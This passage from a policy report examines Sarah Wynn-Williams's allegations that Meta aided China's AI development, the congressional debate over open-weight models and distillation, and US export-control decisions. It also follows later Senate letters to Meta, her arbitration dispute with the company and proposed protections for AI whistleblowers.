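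But profiting from a threat doesn't show that a company helped create it. The 2015 briefings came far too early to have been meant to create a rival to Llama. It is also doubtful that Meta profited overall. Its lobbyists may have had an easier time in Washington in February 2025, but its engineers had a much harder time because R1 had taken away Llama's main attraction, which was being the best free model.

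Hawley's premise was also weak. Google already had the open-weight Gemma models, and OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, so if fear of China helps American open models, it also helps Meta's competitors. The argument is a decent reason to be suspicious when Meta invokes China, but it is not evidence that Meta helped DeepSeek.

### Whether her account answers the warning about China

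Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had sponsored a bill with Grassley to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, for example by putting them at the top of search results. Opponents kept telling her that it would let China dominate. She recalled asking the heads of the FBI and the CIA, who would not endorse the bill but told her that it would not hurt national security. In what she admitted was a "softball" question, Klobuchar then asked Wynn-Williams whether Facebook was an honest broker when it made such warnings.

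Wynn-Williams said that Meta was quick to say any regulation would "let China win on AI", but that no company had done more than Meta to help China gain a technological advantage.

This is a sound argument about trust. If Facebook privately offered to help Beijing do without American suppliers, Congress should not take the company's word on what helps Beijing. But a licensing scheme for AI might still slow American laboratories down, whether or not Meta is sincere in saying so, and plenty of people with no stake in Meta say the same. Senators would have to look at a particular bill to find out whether it would help China. Klobuchar's calls to the FBI and CIA were a better answer to her critics than anything Wynn-Williams could have told her, although they concerned search results, not AI.

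The claim that Meta had done the most is also hard to defend. Wynn-Williams didn't compare Meta with any other company. Nvidia made DeepSeek's chips and Google's researchers published the Transformer, and those contributions are much easier to trace than what Chinese officials learned from a talk on photo tagging.

### The case for American open models

A day earlier, a House subcommittee had come close to the opposite view at a hearing on DeepSeek. In Hendrix and Lennett's transcript, the subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says that open-weight models underpin much of the world's AI infrastructure. He argued that if China's open-weight models became better, the United States would risk losing its leadership to the Chinese Communist Party. Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the full science committee, worried that DeepSeek could become the foundation for applications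 that spread the party's values and "potentially contain hidden vulnerabilities".

They argue that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will build on whichever good model they can get for free. If American companies stop offering one, these developers will use a Chinese model and inherit its censorship and any flaws. They also argue that China would lose little, because it has its own open models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that Alibaba and Tencent had both released models that beat R1 within two months of its launch. Meta makes much the same argument.

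The claim that China would lose little was weak in 2023, when Chinese researchers were adopting the leaked Llama, but much stronger by the time of the hearings. Chinese military buyers also seem to have turned to Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen of the army's tenders that year referred to DeepSeek's models. Babin's claim of hidden vulnerabilities was speculation, but the censorship is easy to check by asking DeepSeek's R1 about Tiananmen Square.

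The House members did not discuss a drawback of their policy. If an American open model is good enough to be adopted in Nairobi, a Chinese arms maker can use it too. To judge whether that trade is worthwhile, policymakers mainly need to know how far the American model is ahead of Chinese ones. China gains almost nothing from a model that only matches what Alibaba gives away, but releasing one that is a year ahead gives China a year of progress.

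### What the government did next

Several large decisions on AI and China followed the hearing, but the reasons officials gave suggest that the decisions were not a response to it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, now marks the rule as defunct. The control on closed model weights ended with the rule, so the government was dropping limits on AI exports a month after senators had accused Meta of arming China with AI.

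The government told Nvidia on 9 April, coincidentally the day of the hearing, that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The administration changed its mind in July and agreed in August to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

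**State AI laws.** In May the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the provision warned that differing state rules would help China, the kind of argument Klobuchar had complained about. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The removal of the moratorium is the decision Wynn-Williams is most likely to have influenced, if she influenced any. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, had questioned Wynn-Williams in April. But Blackburn had asked about children and user data, not Chinese AI, and her stated objection to the moratorium was that it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Trump continued to invoke competition with China after the vote. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state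 AI laws in court, and again presented a single national policy as necessary to win the AI race.

**The AI Action Plan.** The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025 and sided with the House subcommittee on open models. It argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that America therefore needed leading ones "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release a model, and proposed to help by giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Restricting hardware while spreading American models as widely as possible suggests that the administration did not believe Llama had given China a decisive boost.

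Federal policy on open models went in the opposite direction from the one her account suggests. The testimony may still have had some effect, since politicians seldom explain all their reasons.

### Open models in late 2026

Meta became more cautious about open models just as the government embraced them. A week after the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He cited the new safety risks that more powerful AI would bring, and did not mention China as a reason.

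A year later Zuckerberg was again arguing for openness, at least for small models. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026) describes it as much smaller than rivals' leading models and able to run on a computer with a single graphics card. In an essay published with the model, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he also called for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, and that Meta planned more such releases soon.

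Meta has been less open with its stronger models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. In 2024, Meta had published the weights of the largest Llama model it had finished. If it now opens only small models, it will be doing much of what its Senate critics wanted, though probably for commercial reasons.

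Obernolte's fear has largely come true. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, although they remained some months behind the best closed American ones. An American company that releases a small open model today gives Chinese developers little they can't already get at home.

Washington's attention has moved to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A US official told Reuters in November that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese development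 called it one factor among several.

Zuckerberg had defended the practice a month before the advisory. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as wanting to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". He argued that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself in this area. Meta has its own interest in the practice. In December 2025, eight months after Wynn-Williams told the Senate that China had built on Meta's AI, Bloomberg reported that Meta was training its next model using other developers' open models, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

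Controls on open weights would do little to stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers, because the company can collect those answers from a closed model by posing as an ordinary customer. The diffusion rule would have counted the computing used to train a closed model towards the total for another closed model trained heavily on the first one's answers, but it put no new limits on selling those answers.

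## The Senate inquiries from May 2025 to December 2026

While the Trump administration loosened controls on AI exports, senators kept writing to Zuckerberg. Most of their letters concerned harm to children and teenagers, but one returned to Facebook's dealings with Beijing and included a new detail about AI.

### The planned meeting of 2017

Grassley, Hawley and Blackburn signed that letter on 10 September 2025, and Senator Grassley's office (2025) released it. Citing disclosures to Grassley's staff, they wrote that Facebook employees had planned in 2017 to meet officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The planned topics were AI, the Oculus virtual-reality business, content moderation, and application programming interfaces, which let separate computer systems exchange data.

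The senators now had a year, an agency and a list of subjects, which was more specific than anything Wynn-Williams had said about AI briefings at the April hearing. They did not name their source, but Wynn-Williams would have been well placed to know of such a plan. Wynn-Williams (2026) says in *Complaint* that her manager, Joel Kaplan, put her in temporary charge of China policy in January 2017 and that the company fired her that August.

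The planned meeting may never have taken place. The senators evidently did not know, because their first question to Zuckerberg was whether Facebook staff had met the officials. They also did not explain what the employees meant to tell the regulator about AI. It could have been a demonstration of photo tagging or something much more useful. Facebook was also releasing much of its AI work for free at the time. In January 2017 it publicly released PyTorch, its software for building AI models, and Chinese laboratories have used it ever since.

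The senators also quoted a 2015 Facebook document, "Aldrin Security Risks", which listed the traditional targets of Chinese espionage, among them defence secrets, intellectual property and "populations representing internal dissent". It also covered the technical and geopolitical risks of the China plan, including the risk to Facebook's own intellectual property. The document makes it hard for Meta to argue that executives had not understood the danger when they pressed on with Project Aldrin. Its existence is not a scandal, since any competent security team would write such a paper.

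About half of the letter dealt with WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. A whistleblower had told Grassley's office that 87,599 employees could see information about users' devices and that about 41,000 could see users' phone numbers.

The senators made six requests, with a deadline of 24 September. Three were about WhatsApp. In the other three, the senators asked for an answer about the 2017 meeting and any records of it, all records of Project Aldrin, and a list of everything Meta had removed at the request of a foreign government. The investigations subcommittee had already asked for most of this in April. None of the requests mentioned Llama, DeepSeek or the Chinese military.

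### Meta's incomplete answers

In a letter of 11 March 2026, published by Senator Grassley's office (2026), the same three senators reviewed five letters sent since April 2025, including the one about the 2017 meeting, and wrote that Meta had "failed to fully and completely answer". That wording allows for partial answers, but the senators did not say which questions Meta had answered.

The request for records about Llama and China was not among the five letters. It came from a different committee, in the investigations subcommittee's letter of 1 April 2025. The complaint of March 2026 therefore does not show whether Meta handed over those records.

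The senators also changed their description of the 2017 meeting. In September they wrote that employees "planned to meet" the Chinese regulator, but in March they summarised this as Meta having "allegedly met with" its officials. They gave no new evidence for the change, and if Meta had confirmed the meeting, they would surely have mentioned it.

Whistleblowers had given the senators a list of document titles and descriptions. The senators attached it as an appendix and asked for a copy of every record on it by 25 March. When senators ask for all records relating to Project Aldrin, Meta's lawyers decide what counts as related and how hard to look. The lawyers have much less discretion when the request gives a title, because Meta either has that file or does not. The senators also asked for files that had "previously matched" a title, in case somebody had renamed them.

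Their new allegations in March were about children, not China. Citing court filings, they said Meta let an account break its rules on sex trafficking 16 times before removing it. Another Senate hearing on the technology industry was planned for the summer of 2026, and its title was a question about whether this was social media's "Big Tobacco moment".

### What Congress can do about a refusal

A committee would have to issue a subpoena to compel an answer to any of these letters. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's rules, the chairman needs either the agreement of the senior member of the other party or a majority vote. Getting either should not be very difficult in Meta's case, because the company has critics in both parties. In November 2023, the committee subpoenaed the heads of Discord, Snap and X for a hearing on child safety, which Zuckerberg agreed to attend without a subpoena.

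If a company defies a subpoena, the full Senate can vote to have its lawyers ask a federal judge in Washington to order compliance. Anyone who disobeys the order is in contempt of court. The investigations subcommittee used this procedure against Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, who had refused to hand over documents. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena, and a judge ordered Ferrer to comply that August. This procedure is probably the best tool senators have for obtaining documents like the Project Aldrin files.

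The Senate can also refer the refusal to the Justice Department for prosecution as a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But prosecutors decide whether to bring the case, and a conviction punishes the witness without producing the papers. In theory the Senate could have its own officers detain someone until they cooperate, but it has not done so since the 1930s.

It is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to a congressional investigation, even in a voluntary reply to a letter, which gives Meta's lawyers a good reason to write as little as possible. The law is less useful against the old statements that Hawley has talked of referring to the Justice Department, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a charge. Facebook's general counsel testified about Guo Wengui in 2017, and Zuckerberg gave his answer about China's content laws in 2018, so both statements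 were probably too old to prosecute before Wynn-Williams testified to the subcommittee.

### The lawsuit and the complaints to regulators

Wynn-Williams sued Meta on 25 June 2026, challenging the arbitration order and asking the court to stop the arbitration and declare her severance agreement unenforceable. She argues that she signed the agreement under duress. Her lawyers also rely on a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse to arbitrate the dispute.

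According to Wynn-Williams's complaint, the emergency arbitrator suggested on 31 March 2025, nine days before the hearing, that the order and her severance agreement barred her from talking informally with American or European lawmakers. He reasoned that legislators might promote the book by repeating its contents. Senators' staff normally learn what a document means by talking to the person who supplied it, and under his interpretation each such conversation could cost her money. A subpoena would have helped here too, because a private contract does not excuse a witness from answering one.

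The dispute later spread to her talks on AI. In March 2026 Meta accused her of "flagrant violations" for appearing at British events on subjects such as digital warfare and AI, although she says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book. The arbitrator now in charge of the case confirmed that she could speak on those subjects. In April, however, he said that she would probably break the order by appearing anywhere she knew, or should know, that the book was on sale. At the Hay Festival in Wales on 31 May she sat through a panel in silence. Meta then asked for sanctions over that too, pointing out that the other panellists were its critics. It was already seeking $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order, in addition to the $50,000 it claims for each disparaging remark.

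*Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Meta's response to the lawsuit, which was that Wynn-Williams was using the courts "to sell books" and that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that she broke her agreement. The second claim overstates the ruling. The emergency arbitrator found only that Meta would probably be able to show a breach, and the full hearing on that question was not due until October 2026. Meta's stronger argument concerns the money she received. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that Meta told a federal judge she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout.

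The complaint also says that she sent the SEC a 78-page report in April 2024 and filed a complaint with the Justice Department in March 2025. The SEC report alleged sexual assault, Chinese access to user data, the removal of American accounts at Beijing's request, and false testimony to Congress on at least three occasions. She sent it eight months before she signed her publishing contract, which weakens Meta's suggestion that her claims are only about selling books, though she may already have been writing one. The SEC investigates in private and the Justice Department seldom confirms what it is investigating, so public silence from either would not mean that it had dropped the matter.

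As she describes it, the SEC report did not deal with Llama, which is unsurprising because she filed it seven months before Reuters reported on ChatBIT. The absence of Llama and Chinese AI from the China section of her 2026 complaint is more telling. The lawsuit is about a contract, so she did not need to repeat every allegation, but the complaint also covers Myanmar and advertising aimed at teenage girls. On China, her lawyers chose censorship, Guo Wengui and user data. They quote an internal Facebook document warning that employees would be responsible for responses to data requests that "could lead to death, torture and incarceration". The complaint contains no comparable document about AI, and her lawyers probably knew which of her claims were easiest to prove.

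In 2022 Wynn-Williams was running Frontier Technology, an initiative of an Australian charity. Frontier Technology and other groups sponsored a shareholder resolution that would have committed Meta to California's Silenced No More Act, which bars agreements that stop departing employees from disclosing unlawful acts at work. The resolution did not concern China, and it could not pass without the support of Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta. The board responded by telling shareholders that Meta did not require non-disparagement clauses that would prevent staff "from discussing workplace conduct". Wynn-Williams now argues that she relied on this promise when she decided to publish. Meta could answer that the board was describing its current employment agreements, while hers was a severance agreement from 2017.

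### Hawley's letter of July 2026

Hawley took up her case three weeks after she sued. His letter to Zuckerberg of 16 July 2026, printed in Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), contained seven requests with a deadline of 14 August. He asked for:

1. Meta's legal bills for the arbitration.
2. Every document that it had submitted there or exchanged with Wynn-Williams.
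3. Records of any effort to monitor her or her family.
4. The basis for the damages that Meta was claiming.
5. Its communications about her with third parties.
6. The name of everyone against whom it had gone to court or arbitration since 2016 to enforce a non-disparagement or confidentiality clause.
7. A detailed explanation of anything in her April 2025 testimony that Meta disputed.

Hawley wrote that his subcommittee was still investigating Meta's business in China and whether its executives had misled Congress. But he asked for no records about China. His requests now concerned Meta's treatment of Wynn-Williams. This shift made some sense because those records are recent and punishing a witness could amount to obstructing the inquiry, but it did nothing to establish whether the AI briefings took place.

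The seventh request is the exception. Meta has called the testimony false in general terms without specifically denying the AI briefings. A full reply would have to say which parts are wrong. But Hawley asked for an explanation only "if you dispute" Wynn-Williams's account, so Meta could avoid discussing the briefings by not disputing that part.

Hawley's summary of Wynn-Williams's testimony on AI went further than she had. According to Hawley, she testified that Meta "helped China's development of its own AI models", that the Chinese military uses these models, that they "steal IP from Americans", and that Meta did this "in an effort to promote Meta's models". She had only cited press reports about Llama and DeepSeek, and guessed that a strong Chinese rival might be useful to Meta. Hawley presented that guess as testimony about Meta's intent. He also conflated two sets of models. The Chinese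 military researchers who built ChatBIT used Llama, but the complaint about stolen intellectual property presumably refers to distillation, which US officials accuse DeepSeek and others of.

In *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, McKinnon (2026) wrote that, by Wynn-Williams's account, Meta had helped the Chinese government develop AI for its military and steal American intellectual property. This expanded the claim again, since Hawley had attributed the theft to the Chinese models without saying that Meta helped. Meta did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

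### Protecting AI insiders

In May 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect people who report dangers in AI, as he had said he would at the April hearing. Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar were among its co-sponsors. Obernolte, who had defended open models in the House, introduced a matching bill there with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

The bill would forbid companies to punish workers for reporting a breach of federal law involving AI, a serious danger to public safety or national security, or a security lapse that could let a foreign entity obtain AI technology. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department took too long. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. These rights could not be waived in an employment contract or arbitration clause.

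The bill would only partly protect someone in Wynn-Williams's position. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the worker's own superiors, so it could have covered an engineer who told Senate staff about AI briefings in Beijing, but it would not cover a memoir. Meta's release of Llama would also be hard to classify as a security lapse, since Meta published the later versions on purpose.

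Wynn-Williams made a broader case for such protection in the annual Orwell lecture in London on 26 November 2026. She said she could not discuss her own case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, she argued that parliaments, the press and the law stand outside the companies that build AI, and that "the people who know are on the inside". She said the industry had learned to "buy silence by contract", and that the public was relying on the people the industry had silenced to warn about its most dangerous product.

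Her argument fits her claim that Facebook briefed Chinese officials on AI better than it fits her claim about Llama. If the briefings happened, employees and internal files are the only likely sources of proof outside China, and the order makes it risky for her to help anyone find that proof. For Llama, outsiders established what is known about ChatBIT by reading published Chinese papers.

The order was still in force a week after the lecture, when *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted an essay in which Wynn-Williams described rehearsing sentences in case a word produced "the next legal letter". In the lecture, she had welcomed British prime minister Andy Burnham's promise to restrict non-disclosure agreements, but asked for a complete ban and for the change to apply to existing agreements. Burnham's proposal would let victims of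 crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone, but it would usually not cover an engineer who thought an AI model was unsafe.
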